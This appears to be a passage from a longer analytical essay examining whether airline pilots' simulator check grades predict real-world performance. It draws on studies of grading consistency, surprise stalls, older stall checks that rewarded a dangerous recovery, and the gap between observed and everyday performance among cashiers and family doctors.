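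No airline or regulator appears to have published a correlation between pilots' grades in simulator checks and their later line checks, flight-data records or incidents. *Best Practices in Pilot Selection* (Broach, Schroeder and Gildea, 2019), a review for the FAA, found that researchers had paid little attention to measures of job performance. They usually compared selection tests with training results, which can include an instructor's verdict on a new pilot's first 25 to 40 hours on the line. *Airline Pilots' Experiences in and Reactions to Their Check Rides* (2003), a national survey of US pilots, notes that few studies have examined the checks themselves.

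Smith et al. used airline records to follow new regional pilots through classroom and simulator training, supervised flights, and any line checks the airlines had documented.

### The closest evidence

One European charter airline graded applicants in a simulator check flight before hiring. About three years after the pilots joined, researchers used training records to class them as standard or below standard. The simulator grade and earlier flying experience together predicted the right class for 73.8% of the pilots. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many pilots were up to standard. If 74% were, predicting success for everyone would have been just as accurate. The training records also probably include later simulator sessions, in which case the study partly measured how well one simulator grade predicts later ones.

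The most encouraging result comes from light aircraft. In *Effects of Ground-Based Aircraft Simulator Motion Conditions Upon Prediction of Pilot Proficiency* (Koonce, 1974), 90 pilots flew a mission of ten manoeuvres in a simulator on two separate days, then flew the same mission in a small twin-engined aeroplane. Observers recorded performance on detailed scales, and two observers watching the same flight agreed closely (correlations of 0.77 to 0.97). Koonce concluded that simulator performance predicted proficiency in the aeroplane "to a high degree". The number of hours a pilot had flown in the past six months predicted proficiency poorly, about as well as the pilot's age did.

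Koonce also varied how the simulator moved. Motion tended to reduce pilots' errors in the simulator, but this advantage did not carry over to the aeroplane. The simulator predicted performance in the aeroplane best with sustained motion. With "washout" motion, in which the cabin gives an initial push and then drifts back to neutral, it predicted no better than with no motion. Koonce explained this by suggesting that a simulator predicts well when pilots perform consistently in it from day to day, however many errors they make. This fits the surgical evidence, in which a cheap box with consistent scores predicted performance better than an expensive machine.

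The setting was favourable, since the pilots had already flown the mission twice. A later experiment, in which pilots passed or failed on a single first attempt, gave a much worse result. In *The Effectiveness of a Personal Computer Aviation Training Device* (2005), Taylor, Talleur and colleagues gave 75 pilots an instrument proficiency check, a test of flying without outside visual references. A third took it on a personal computer with flight controls, a third in a more elaborate ground trainer and a third in a light aeroplane. Within two weeks, all 75 repeated the check in the aeroplane with a different examiner, who did not know the first result.

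| Result of first check | Passed second check | Failed second check |
|---|---|---|
| Passed (24 pilots) | 14 | 10 |
| Failed (51 pilots) | 28 | 23 |

Of the pilots who passed the first check, 58% passed the second, compared with 55% of those who failed the first. The correlation between the two results is 0.03, and with 75 pilots the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.26.

Simulation alone does not explain the poor agreement between the two checks, because a third of the pilots took both in an aeroplane. Some pilots had little experience of the equipment, and the overall pass rate rose from 32% to 56%, so many may have been getting used to it. A pass-or-fail result also leaves out most of what Koonce's detailed scales recorded. If two checks of the same manoeuvres, two weeks apart, agree no better than chance, neither can be expected to predict much else.

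Taylor and colleagues nevertheless called their findings compelling evidence for allowing these checks on personal computers, because pilots from all three groups did about equally well in the aeroplane afterwards. That result compares groups, not individual pilots. They also report an earlier study in which 59 pilots regained permission to fly on instruments through a check in a ground trainer, but only 22 of them then passed a check in an aeroplane.

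Neither experiment tested airline pilots, who train more often, use far better simulators, and pass at much higher rates. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how well airline simulator checks predict performance on the line, but together they suggest that the quality of the grading matters at least as much as the quality of the simulator.

### Checks at three airlines

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau has published unusually detailed results from airline checks. *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment* (Todd and Thomas, 2013) uses simulator and line grades from three airlines flying large passenger jets to examine whether pilots with little experience were less competent. The question had become urgent after a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, which led the US Congress to require 1,500 hours of flying experience from new airline co-pilots.

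The simulator checks covered abnormal events such as engine failures, and the line checks covered normal flying. Airline A supplied grades for second officers, who relieve the other pilots during the cruise, and Airlines B and C supplied them for first officers, or co-pilots. Examiners graded most items from 1 to 5. Todd and Thomas treated 1 as below standard, 2 and 3 as meeting it, and 4 and 5 as exceeding it.

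Every pilot eventually passed both kinds of check, although some at Airline C failed items in a line check and had to pass another. The results differed in how many pilots exceeded the standard. The table shows the share who did so for leadership (which Airline B called "command" in the simulator) and for situation awareness, a pilot's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

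| Airline | Item | Check | Under 1,500 hours | Over 1,500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Situation awareness | Simulator | 74% | 88% |
| A | Leadership | Line | 78% | 95% |
| B | Situation awareness | Simulator | 26% | 68% |
| B | Command | Simulator | 11% | 66% |
| C | Situation awareness | Simulator | 36% | 75% |
| C | Leadership and management | Simulator | 39% | 75% |
| C | Leadership and management | Line | 25% | 52% |

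No other item separated low-hour from high-hour pilots at all three airlines. Most of the differences in technique turned up at only one.

The gap in situation awareness appears only in the simulator checks, possibly because emergencies expose a weakness that doesn't show on ordinary flights. However, only Airline C graded situation awareness under that name in both settings. Airline B's line checks had separate grades for awareness of traffic and terrain, and on those grades seven of the ten low-hour pilots (70%) exceeded the standard, compared with about 96% of the others.

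Airline B also passed pilots who had needed a second attempt at a manoeuvre, so a pass could hide large differences in performance. About 21% of the low-hour pilots had to repeat the engine-out landing, compared with 3% of the high-hour pilots.

Todd and Thomas did not report whether the pilots with the best simulator grades also had the best line grades. They compared groups, which differed in size between the two settings. Airline A supplied 473 simulator records but only 197 line records. Group percentages don't show how closely individual pilots' simulator and line results were related. If 75% of pilots exceed the standard in the simulator and 75% do so on the line, the correlation could be anything from −0.33 to 1, depending on how many pilots exceed it in both.

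Even a pilot-by-pilot correlation between simulator and line check grades would be hard to interpret, because the two checks cover different work. An airline mainly wants a simulator check to predict how a pilot will handle a real emergency, and a line check hardly ever includes one. A low correlation could mean that simulator grades measure ability poorly, or that handling an engine fire and managing a routine flight call for different abilities. Pilots also expect trouble in a simulator check, and experiments with surprise stalls suggest that this affects how they perform.

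A high correlation would also be suspect. Todd and Thomas warn that examiners may mark according to rank, giving a newcomer a 3 and an experienced pilot a 4 for a good performance. There was some sign of this in Airline B's data, where low-hour pilots' grades seemed to stop at 3 and high-hour pilots' grades clustered around 3 and 4. Since a pilot needed a 4 to exceed the standard, marking by rank could by itself produce large differences in the table.

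If examiners let rank influence their grades in both settings, they will also create a correlation between the two sets of grades. Suppose half of an airline's pilots are junior and all are equally skilled, but examiners grade juniors one point lower in both checks. If the grades otherwise vary at random, with a standard deviation of half a point, simulator and line grades will correlate 0.50. An analyst who ignored rank might mistake this for evidence that the simulator check predicts line performance reasonably well.

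The published analysis is also inconsistent about how well cadets (pilots whom the airline had trained from the start) communicate. At Airline B, 95.5% of cadets exceeded the standard for communication on the line, compared with 84.9% of pilots hired with experience. In the discussion section, however, this result is interpreted as a sign that cadets communicate less well.

Todd and Thomas conclude that hiring cadets is a valid option for airlines and that there was no evidence that low-hour pilots were less competent. The first conclusion is reasonable if the airlines' standard is a good one. The inexperienced pilots did satisfy the examiners, but using their pass rate as evidence of competence is circular because it assumes that satisfying the examiners predicts safe flying, which is the question in doubt.

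### Consistent grading

Airlines and their advisers have worked hard to make grades consistent. George Mason University's *Scientific Evaluation of Aircrew Performance* reports that grades from a regional airline's LOEs (complete simulated flights) had an internal consistency of 0.75 for teamwork and 0.66 for technical performance. This statistic is high when crews that do well in one part of the flight also tend to do well in the others, and researchers usually look for at least 0.70. Examiners graded teamwork at least as consistently as technique, which is evidence against the view that teamwork is too vague to grade.

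Neither figure would rule out good prediction. With a reliability of 0.66, a test could still correlate up to 0.81 with a perfectly measured criterion. But internal consistency is measured within a single session. An examiner who forms a good impression of a crew in the first few minutes may mark everything afterwards a little higher, which raises consistency without adding information. A crew having a bad day may also perform badly throughout the session. Retesting the same pilots on another day, with another examiner, would catch both problems. The light-aircraft pilots' checks failed this kind of retest.

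Agreement between examiners at the same airline was also high, at 0.86 for teamwork and 0.85 for technical grades. The agreement index compares the spread of examiners' grades for the same performance with the spread expected from random marking. Examiners who gave every crew a 3 would agree perfectly, but their grades would not show which crews were better.

Scales with few grades encourage examiners to give most pilots the same grade. Johnson and Goldsmith found that when airlines used only three levels, such as "acceptable", "debrief" and "repeat", examiners rated virtually every performance "acceptable". Their analyses suggested that examiners could reliably distinguish three or four levels of acceptable performance, so they recommended a scale with at least four points, only one of them for unacceptable performance. A three-level scale may be enough to decide who can keep flying, but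 it leaves almost no variation in grades for predicting performance on the line.

To keep examiners' grading consistent, Johnson and Goldsmith had them watch a video of a crew, grade it independently and compare their grades with a reference set that supervisors had agreed on. They measured whether an examiner's grades rose and fell with the reference grades, and how far apart the two sets were on average. An examiner who marks everyone one point too low would do well on the first measure but still fail people who should pass.

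They also advised against calculating the overall grade from a checklist of expected behaviours, because a pilot can do everything on the list and still make a critical error that the list doesn't cover. Grading without such a calculation leaves room for the examiner's own judgment but makes grades somewhat less uniform.

All this work brings examiners closer to the airline's standard, but it doesn't show whether the standard predicts performance on the line. George Mason University says validity is often harder to establish than reliability, and gives the example of checking a bathroom scale against a doctor's scale. Airlines have no similarly trusted measure of pilot performance to check their grades against.

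Crew grades are a further problem because airlines keep changing who flies with whom. If a crew's grade is the average of two equally important and unrelated contributions, one from each pilot, then each pilot's ability will correlate only 0.71 with the grade, even without measurement error. A strong captain can get a weak co-pilot through an LOE, and both may be flying with other people the following week.

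### Evidence-based training

Many airlines have begun to change what they test as well as how they grade it. Traditional checks repeat a fixed list of manoeuvres, based largely on accidents in early jets. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, published a manual for an alternative called evidence-based training. The evidence is mainly about what goes wrong, and comes from accident and incident reports, flight-data recordings and unobtrusive observation of normal flights. Planners use it to decide which threats crews should face in the simulator and how often, and the programmes differ between generations of aircraft.

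A typical session begins with a realistic flight in which the examiner assesses the crew. The pilots then practise manoeuvres that need physical skill, before flying more scenarios designed for learning. The examiner grades broad competencies, including manual flying, communication, workload management, and problem-solving and decision-making. In one common grading system, the grade depends on how many of the expected behaviours the pilot showed, how often, and how safely the flight turned out. During an engine failure, the examiner therefore observes how a pilot thinks and works with others, as well as how they complete the manoeuvre. European rules adopted in 2020 let airlines replace the usual recurring simulator checks with an approved programme of this kind.

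Choosing scenarios from real operations makes the test a better sample of the work. Separate grades for separate competencies should also help instructors decide what to teach, but examiners may not be able to grade them independently. In a US Air Force study, raters judged 171 fighter pilots on 31 items meant to cover eight aspects of performance, and a single factor accounted for 92.5% of the variance in the ratings. The raters seem to have mostly recorded their overall opinion of each pilot.

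The name "evidence-based training" can also mislead, because the evidence supports the choice of scenarios but does not establish whether the grades predict performance. As of 2026, no airline appears to have published operational results that link pilots' competency grades to their later performance on the line.

### The airline safety record

Defenders of the checks can point to how rarely airliners crash. *Airline Pilots' Experiences in and Reactions to Their Check Rides* puts the chance of surviving a flight in the United States at more than 99.99%, and attributes this partly to rigorous training and evaluation. That figure is far too low, since at exactly 99.99%, an industry with 10,000 flights a day would lose the equivalent of one full aircraft every day.

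The airlines' safety record is real, but it results from a whole system of safeguards. Suppose a pilot makes a potentially fatal error on one flight in 1,000. The other pilot misses one in ten of these errors, and automatic warnings and standard procedures fail to catch one in a hundred of those that remain. That leaves one crash per million flights. If the airline abolished its checks and pilots then made twice as many errors, the rate would rise to one crash per 500,000 flights. An airline with 500 flights a day would expect a crash about every three years instead of every five or six. That would be a terrible change, but nearly everyone would still arrive safely, and it could take decades of records to be sure that the crash rate had risen. An excellent safety record therefore doesn't show whether the checks do a great deal or nothing.

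There is also no comparison group, because pilots who fail the checks may not fly. Broach and colleagues mention failures of basic airmanship in two 2009 accidents, the Buffalo crash and the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. Both crews were qualified airline pilots. These accidents, like any others involving pilot error, show that passing a check does not guarantee good performance on the line, but counting accidents cannot show how many more the checks prevented.

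Todd and Thomas cite research in which US commuter and air-taxi pilots had a fatal crash rate 10 to 45 times that of pilots at major airlines. Commuter and air-taxi pilots also take regular checks, so simply having checks can't explain the major airlines' lower rate. The checks themselves may differ, though, as do the aircraft, the airports and often the number of pilots on board.

Another study they cite looked at pilots with airline-level licences flying light aircraft, mostly without an airline's procedures and equipment. These pilots had fewer fatal accidents and fewer pilot-caused accidents than private pilots with similar exposure, except in aerobatics. This is better evidence that something about the pilots themselves contributes to safety. It could be selection, training, experience or checking, and the comparison can't separate them.

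Accidents are too rare to show how well a simulator check predicts an individual pilot's safety. Suppose a check could divide pilots into two equal groups, one with a crash risk of two per million flights and the other with a risk of one per million. Over 10,000 flights each, about 2% of pilots in the riskier group and 1% in the safer group would have a crash. The correlation between the check result and having a crash would be about 0.04. Most researchers would dismiss a test with a correlation that low, although an airline would badly want to know which pilots had twice the risk.

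Events that happen more often, such as approaches that are too fast or too high close to the runway, would make a better criterion, and airlines can already find them in their flight data. An analyst would have to know which pilot was flying each approach, and allow for the weather and the airport. Johnson and Goldsmith add that flight data can't replace an expert observer for the behavioural and mental side of the job. For example, the data can show that a crew abandoned a landing, but not how many times the co-pilot had to ask for it.

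## Announced emergencies and surprise emergencies

Pilots usually know what to expect in a simulator check, because the rules list the manoeuvres and the same ones are tested each time. When something goes wrong on an ordinary flight, a pilot has to notice it, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. When an examiner announces the emergency, the pilot can skip most of these steps and just carry out the response.

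Announcing emergencies can change which pilot looks better. In an invented example, one pilot recognises 95% of emergencies and handles 95% of those correctly, or about 90% of all emergencies. Another recognises only 60% but handles 97% of those correctly, or about 58% of all emergencies. If the examiner announces every emergency, recognition no longer counts, and the second pilot gets the higher grade.

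Predictable simulator sessions can encourage pilots to misread problems during take-off. According to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, pilots in a simulator quickly interpret the slightest oddity during take-off as an engine failure, and they are usually right. But in US records of take-offs that crews abandoned at high speed, more than 96% had other causes, such as burst tyres and collisions with animals. Boeing engineers analysed 69 abandoned take-offs from a study of runway overruns and found that the crew had misread the cause in 54% of them. The rate across all abandoned take-offs is probably lower, because overruns are the cases that ended badly.

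### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how much the presentation of an emergency matters. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator, according to a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* lists the three emergencies used: a stall, a sudden change of wind close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off.

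When the emergencies matched the versions used in training, all 18 pilots responded correctly to all three. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not seen in training, they took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors. Since nobody had failed the familiar versions, an airline could not have used those results to find out which pilots would struggle with the unfamiliar ones.

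Geven's explanation is that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and that standard drills leave this skill out. Another possible explanation is that the unfamiliar versions were harder. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

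### A surprise stall for 45 airline pilots

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot reduces this angle, called the angle of attack, by lowering the nose. On many airliners, a device called a stick shaker rattles the control column to warn that a stall is close.

In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2014) gave 45 pilots from nine airlines a surprise stall in the FAA's Boeing 737 simulator. They had briefed the pilots beforehand on the recovery procedure, which is to disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust, push the nose down until the warning stops, level the wings, adjust thrust as needed, retract the speed brakes and return to the intended path.

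The researchers described the first flight as a familiarisation exercise. Each pilot flew an approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington on autopilot, expecting to break off the landing near the end and fly away by hand. At about 2,100 feet, the researchers introduced a tailwind that built to 74 knots in five seconds. This cut the aircraft's speed through the air, causing the wing to stall. All 45 pilots later agreed that the event had surprised them, and 37 strongly agreed.

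| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it correctly (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Held the nose down until the warning stopped | 19 |
| Put lowering the nose ahead of levelling the wings | 20 |
| Kept almost entirely off the rudder pedals | 23 |
| Added thrust at the right point | 34 |
| All four | 10 |

Every pilot recovered, but some recovered much more safely than others. One co-pilot kept pushing the nose down, banked less than 15 degrees and lost 610 feet. Another co-pilot from the same airline applied full thrust and raised the nose, then rolled to 73 degrees of bank and lost 1,700 of the roughly 1,950 feet available. This pilot kept saying "get the nose down" without doing it, and afterwards could not explain why. Surprise can therefore interfere with carrying out a response even when the pilot has recognised the problem.

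After the surprise, the pilots trained on two kinds of stall, one in a turn at low altitude and one at high altitude. They practised each at least three times, until an instructor had rated two recoveries as adequate or better. They then took one announced check on each. The instructors rated recoveries from 1 (excellent) to 6 (loss of control). The average check score was better than 2, which met the researchers' "desired" standard.

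Surprise alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the 10 correct recoveries out of 45 in the surprise stall and the good results in the checks, because the pilots were trained between the two. Many were not yet proficient on their first training run, even though they knew a stall was coming, so some of the errors in the surprise stall probably reflected a lack of skill.

The announced stalls also differed from the surprise stall in that the air was calm and a tone signaled when to recover. The instructors rated the checks, whereas the researchers scored the surprise stall from recordings, and the 10 include only pilots who got every part right. The researchers called one of their limits, an inch of pedal movement, arbitrary.

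Schroeder and colleagues used an extreme tailwind because they expected that most pilots would otherwise notice the falling speed, or react to the stick shaker, before the wing stalled. The experiment therefore tested how pilots recover from a surprise stall, not how often they would let one develop. Pilots may be much better at preventing stalls than at recovering from them.

The errors were concentrated among some of the pilots. Ten pilots got all four parts right, compared with the three or so expected if success at each part had been independent of success at the others. Some pilots were therefore probably better all round, although the parts are also physically connected, which could explain some of the difference. A surprise test can distinguish between pilots who would all pass an announced check, but the study did not follow the pilots to find out whether the better ones also did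 better in regular service.

### The same pilots with and without warning

The 2017 experiment by Landman and colleagues is a cleaner test of surprise because the same 20 airline pilots faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. Half faced the surprise stall first. All had already practised eight recoveries in the simulator, four from stalls, and had repeated the last one until they could push the nose down firmly enough without gaining too much speed.

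For the expected stall, the researchers told pilots that something would stall the aircraft when they passed a landmark. For the surprise stall, they used a cover story, telling pilots that a new part of the experiment was about illusions of movement. The pilots prepared to climb at the landmark and report what they felt. Just before the pilots reached it, the researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale near the throttles, which drew their eyes away from the instruments, and then triggered the stall.

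The researchers checked four things in the simulator's recordings:

| Action | Stall expected (of 20) | Stall a surprise (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off automatic thrust early | 11 | 6 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Kept the nose down enough to avoid further warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim control to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of these criteria when surprised, and none met more. On average, pilots first responded after 4.1 seconds and lost 1,693 feet when surprised, compared with 2.0 seconds and 1,508 feet when they knew the stall was coming. No pilot approached a critical safety limit in either condition.

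In the second row, 16 pilots began correctly when they expected the stall, but only six did when surprised. At least ten of those 16 therefore got it wrong without warning, so a pilot who passed this part of the announced test had at most a 38% chance of passing the surprise version. The correlation between the two results was at most 0.33. Other measures, such as speed, could agree better across the two tests, since a pilot who is faster than colleagues with warning may also be faster without it.

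Pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the surprise condition and 1.4 in the other, so the cover story worked. Their anxiety ratings did not differ significantly, which suggests that the main problem was mistaken expectations rather than fear. Several pilots said something similar, and one described having to switch to a different mental image of the task.

Some of the delay probably came from looking away from the instruments, so surprise alone may not explain the slower responses. Pilots in the experiment did remark, however, that the distraction was very realistic. The practice session was also short. Half the pilots failed to keep the nose down enough even when they expected the stall, and fully trained pilots might perform better when surprised. Even so, the comparison between the two conditions is much more convincing than the one in the FAA study, because differences in training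 or between groups of pilots cannot explain the result.

### Practising without warning

If surprise makes pilots perform worse, airlines could try to train them for it. A later Dutch experiment compared two ways of practising with the same faults. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 practice runs with engine or rudder failures in a simulated light twin-engined aeroplane, a type most of them had not flown recently, or ever, in their airline work.

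Ten pilots had predictable training. Their instructors told them what would fail and how to respond, grouped the runs by type of failure and often repeated them exactly. For the other ten, the instructors mixed the failures and varied the timing, the wind and the side on which the engine failed. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong. After the first run of each pair, the instructors told them what had failed and how to respond.

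Everyone then flew a new test in which one engine slowly lost power and the rudder later became much less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. When one engine is weak, adding power from the other turns the aircraft and tends to roll it, which is harder to correct at low speed. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse.

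During practice, the pilots given unpredictable failures had taken longer to identify them. An examiner who graded the practice runs on speed might therefore have preferred the other group, which later did worse when faced with something new.

The groups did equally well in a separate surprise test with a faulty airspeed display, a problem unrelated to the failures they had practised. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots the principles behind those failures without making them better at handling surprises in general. Each group had only ten pilots, and the main test took place on the same day as the practice, so it is unclear how long the advantage lasts.

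Broader training for surprise may be possible. *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study for the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), had 40 pilots from the Dutch airline KLM try a simple technique for regaining composure. The technique helped them collect information after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching followed by simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone, although pilots would need repeated practice to keep the benefit.

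### When the check rewarded the wrong response

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right response, but for many years the standard check on stalls encouraged a wrong one. Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and accident investigator, recalls in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* that pilots had to recover from a stall warning without losing altitude, which they did by adding power and carefully controlling the nose. The exercises became so predictable that airline pilots could all do them easily.

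The test standard called for "minimal loss of altitude", which the FAA had meant to allow for the aircraft's weight, height and other conditions. The FAA's *Possible Misinterpretation of the Practical Test Standards (PTS) Language* (2010) warned that some training programmes stressed holding altitude or had set a fixed limit in feet. Both practices were easy to grade but dangerous to teach, because a pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, and this usually loses height. The FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) adds that full power can push the nose further up at low speed if the engines are mounted below the wings.

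The simulators made the problem harder to notice because earlier standards for them dealt mainly with the speed at which an aircraft stalls and gave little attention to how it handles beyond the stall warning, according to the FAA's *FSTD Evaluation and Qualification for Full Stall Training Tasks* (2018). Airlines therefore had pilots recover at the warning, before the wing had fully stalled. In *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2010), David Carbaugh of Boeing described the resulting exercise as a scripted manoeuvre that pilots often flew with precision to prepare for a checkride. He called the emphasis on altitude unrealistic, since most stall accidents begin with enough height for a safe recovery.

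In December 1996, an Airborne Express DC-8 crashed in Virginia after its crew stalled it on purpose during a test flight, killing all six people on board. Cox writes that a senior manager had insisted on recovering with power, and that the company's simulator had reinforced that method. Both pilots left the nose high while the aircraft fell. They knew a stall was coming, so surprise can't explain how they began the recovery. They used the wrong method, which the older announced checks would have rewarded.

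The 2009 crash near Buffalo is harder to interpret because the captain may have been following bad training, reacting instinctively, or both. He repeatedly pulled the nose up, which Cox considers consistent with the old goal of staying level. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* (2025) attributes the crash to misjudgment after an unexpected stall, and notes that the crew overrode the automatic safety system. Many aircraft have such a system, called a stick pusher, which moves the control column forward to lower the nose. Instructors told the FAA that pilots usually pull back against it the first time they feel it, whatever they have learned in the classroom.

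More consistent grading would not have solved the problem, because even if examiners had agreed perfectly about who lost the least altitude, the pilots with the best grades might have been the ones who had learned the wrong response most thoroughly. An airline instructor who commented on Cox's column remembers ignoring company policy in the 1990s and teaching pilots to lower the nose first, and all of them still passed. If that is typical, the check could not separate pilots who had learned a safe recovery from those who had learned a dangerous one.

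### What the new rules test

The FAA corrected the procedure in stages. In 2012, it told airlines in *AC 120-109* to make reducing the angle of attack the first priority and to stop grading pilots against a fixed loss of altitude. A 2013 rule required airlines, by March 2019, to train pilots to recover from full stalls. The agency also changed its simulator standards in 2016. A simulator for full-stall training must now reproduce the shaking, weaker controls and unpredictable rolling that can occur in a real stall, and a pilot with experience of such stalls must normally evaluate it.

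Realism probably matters less for basic training than these requirements suggest, as with surgical simulators. Schroeder and colleagues divided their 45 pilots among three computer models of a stall, and instructors' ratings in the final checks did not differ significantly between the groups. A later University of Toronto experiment, reported in AVweb's *Study*, found that 15 professional pilots recovered equally well from four types of simulated full stall. But in the FAA's surprise stall, pilots banked more steeply and lost more height with the model built from flight data than with the older model. A simulator good enough to teach a procedure may still make a surprise seem easier to survive than it would be in the aircraft.

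Manoeuvres in the formal check are still announced. According to the FAA's 2017 guidance, airlines may use surprise in training, but "surprise should not be used during checking." The examiner sets up an impending stall and grades how promptly the pilot recognises it and whether they recover correctly. Pilots must experience a full stall in training, but examiners do not check their recovery from one.

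Full-stall training also requires pilots to wait beyond the first warning, which they should never do in flight. One experiment compared 20 pilots who trained this way with 20 who recovered immediately from stalls already in progress. In a later surprise test, the pilots who had waited in training lowered the nose less forcefully and felt more time pressure. They seemed somewhat better at recognising the signs of a stall, though that difference just missed statistical significance.

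There are good reasons to keep surprise out of checks. An examiner can surprise a pilot with a particular event only once, so it is hard to measure whether the result would be the same on another day. Pilots would also warn one another about popular scenarios, and a pilot could lose permission to fly because of a single odd event. It is also difficult to surprise everyone equally. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) included extra surprising scenarios because of doubts that enough pilots would be surprised.

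The certificate covers much less than people may assume. It shows that a pilot can recover from an impending stall when a stall is likely to come up. Airlines could test more without elaborate tricks, by varying which failure occurs and when. The "First Look" in the FAA's alternative programme already removes one of the pilot's advantages, the chance to practise first.

Cox thinks the reforms have clearly worked for airlines, because no US airline pilot caused an accident by mishandling a stall between the 2009 crash and the time of writing. From 1996 to 2008, stalls led to accidents involving four large jets and 16 turboprops in the United States. However, the run without such accidents began three years before the FAA changed its guidance and ten years before full-stall training became compulsory. Airlines also had to hire more experienced co-pilots during this period. The new training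 may well have helped, but the timing suggests it was not the only cause.

### Surprise in the simulator and in the air

All the stall experiments described here, including the surprise tests, took place in simulators, so they compare one kind of simulator performance with another. David Woods, an engineering professor quoted in Aviation Week, says that pilots tend to respond faster in a simulator, and that a response taking five to ten seconds there might take twice as long in a real aircraft. Flight recorders from eight real abandoned take-offs showed reaction times of 4.1 to 9.2 seconds, averaging 6.5.

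If Woods is right, the surprise experiments probably understate how much performance falls in a real emergency. Pilots in a simulator know that they can't be killed and that something unusual is likely to happen. But real surprises may be gentler than a 74-knot tailwind, and most do no harm, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

EASA's report describes work by Janeen Kochan that tested pilots in the air rather than in a ground simulator. They flew a Learjet adapted as an in-flight simulator, and the way it handled changed unexpectedly. Greater flying expertise did not significantly improve their ability to cope, but good judgment did, even among pilots with less expertise. Although the pilots were really flying, they knew that someone was assessing them as part of an experiment.

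## Performance when observed and performance in ordinary work

Everyone who takes a checkride knows that it is a test, as the pilots in Kochan's Learjet did. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988), in *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance*, distinguished maximum performance, which is what someone can do when trying hard under observation, from typical performance, which is what they do in ordinary work. A measure captures maximum performance when people know that they are being assessed, accept an instruction to try their best, and have to keep up the effort only briefly. Unlike a routine night flight, a checkride fits this description closely.

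Sackett and colleagues compared supermarket cashiers' speed on ordinary shifts with their speed in a timed test. Tills recorded how many items a minute the cashiers processed on shifts, and in the test they rang up standard loads of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could. The two speeds correlated 0.14 among new cashiers and 0.32 among experienced ones. At a correlation of 0.14, a new cashier in the faster half on the test had about a 54% chance of being in the faster half at work. The test used the same till and the same kind of groceries as the job, so a lack of realism can't explain much of the difference between test and shift performance.

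Later research has found a closer relationship, though not a very close one. *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), a meta-analysis by Beus and Whitman, puts the estimated true correlation at 0.42. This corresponds to a 64% chance that the better of two people on one measure is also better on the other. Ability was more strongly related to maximum performance than to typical performance, which makes sense if observation pushes everyone to try hard, because differences in effort then matter less. In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson tested part of this explanation by having 138 people search the internet. People put in more effort and sustained it better under maximum-performance conditions.

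If everyone eased off by the same amount in ordinary work, their results would fall but their ranking would stay the same. The correlation drops only if some people ease off more than others. Suppose typical performance equals maximum performance minus some amount of slack, and that slack is unrelated to ability. Then

r = 1 / √(1 + k²)

where k is the spread of slack divided by the spread of maximum performance. For r = 0.42, k is about 2.2. On these assumptions, people differ about twice as much in how far they fall short of their best as in how good their best is.

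### Doctors whose patients were actors

Medical researchers have tested the gap between observed and ordinary performance more directly than aviation researchers have, by secretly sending actors to doctors as patients. *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues, 1991) compared how 34 Dutch family doctors treated the same four cases in their own practices and in an examination.

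The doctors had agreed at least a year earlier to see actors posing as patients, but did not know when the actors would come or what they would complain of. The cases were a tension headache, acute diarrhoea, a painful shoulder and a diabetes check-up. No doctor spotted an actor during the visits to their practices. Five months later, the doctors went to a medical school, where different actors played the same cases. The researchers told the doctors to do their best and take as long as they needed. In both settings the actors recorded what the doctors did, using national standards that separated necessary actions from optional and superfluous ones.

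| Across all four cases | Ordinary practice | Examination | Correlation between settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary actions (of 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 | 0.00 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 | 0.05 |
| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 | −0.04 |
| Minutes spent | 38.7 | 55.6 | 0.49 |

Doctors did about 49% more in the examination than in practice. More troubling for a certifying body, doctors who took more of the necessary actions in the examination were no more likely than the others to take them in practice. With 34 doctors, the true correlation between examination and practice for all actions could plausibly be from −0.37 to 0.30, so a weak relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely. Four cases are also very few for judging a doctor.

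Rethans and colleagues found a more promising result when they divided the share of a doctor's actions that were necessary by the time taken. This score correlated 0.45 between the two settings, or 0.77 without the diabetes case. They concluded that examinations can predict practice if they take efficiency and time into account. That seems too generous, because the consistency was mostly in how fast doctors worked. Time alone correlated 0.49, while the share of necessary actions alone correlated only 0.08.

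The lower scores in practice do not necessarily mean worse care. About 68% of what doctors did in practice was necessary, compared with 60% in the examination. The doctors took only 34% of the necessary actions for the diabetes patient, but explained that they would normally spread these over several visits. The actors were also very satisfied with nearly all the consultations. When an examination is scored by counting actions, doctors get higher marks for a thoroughness that they don't always have time for in practice and that their patients may not need.

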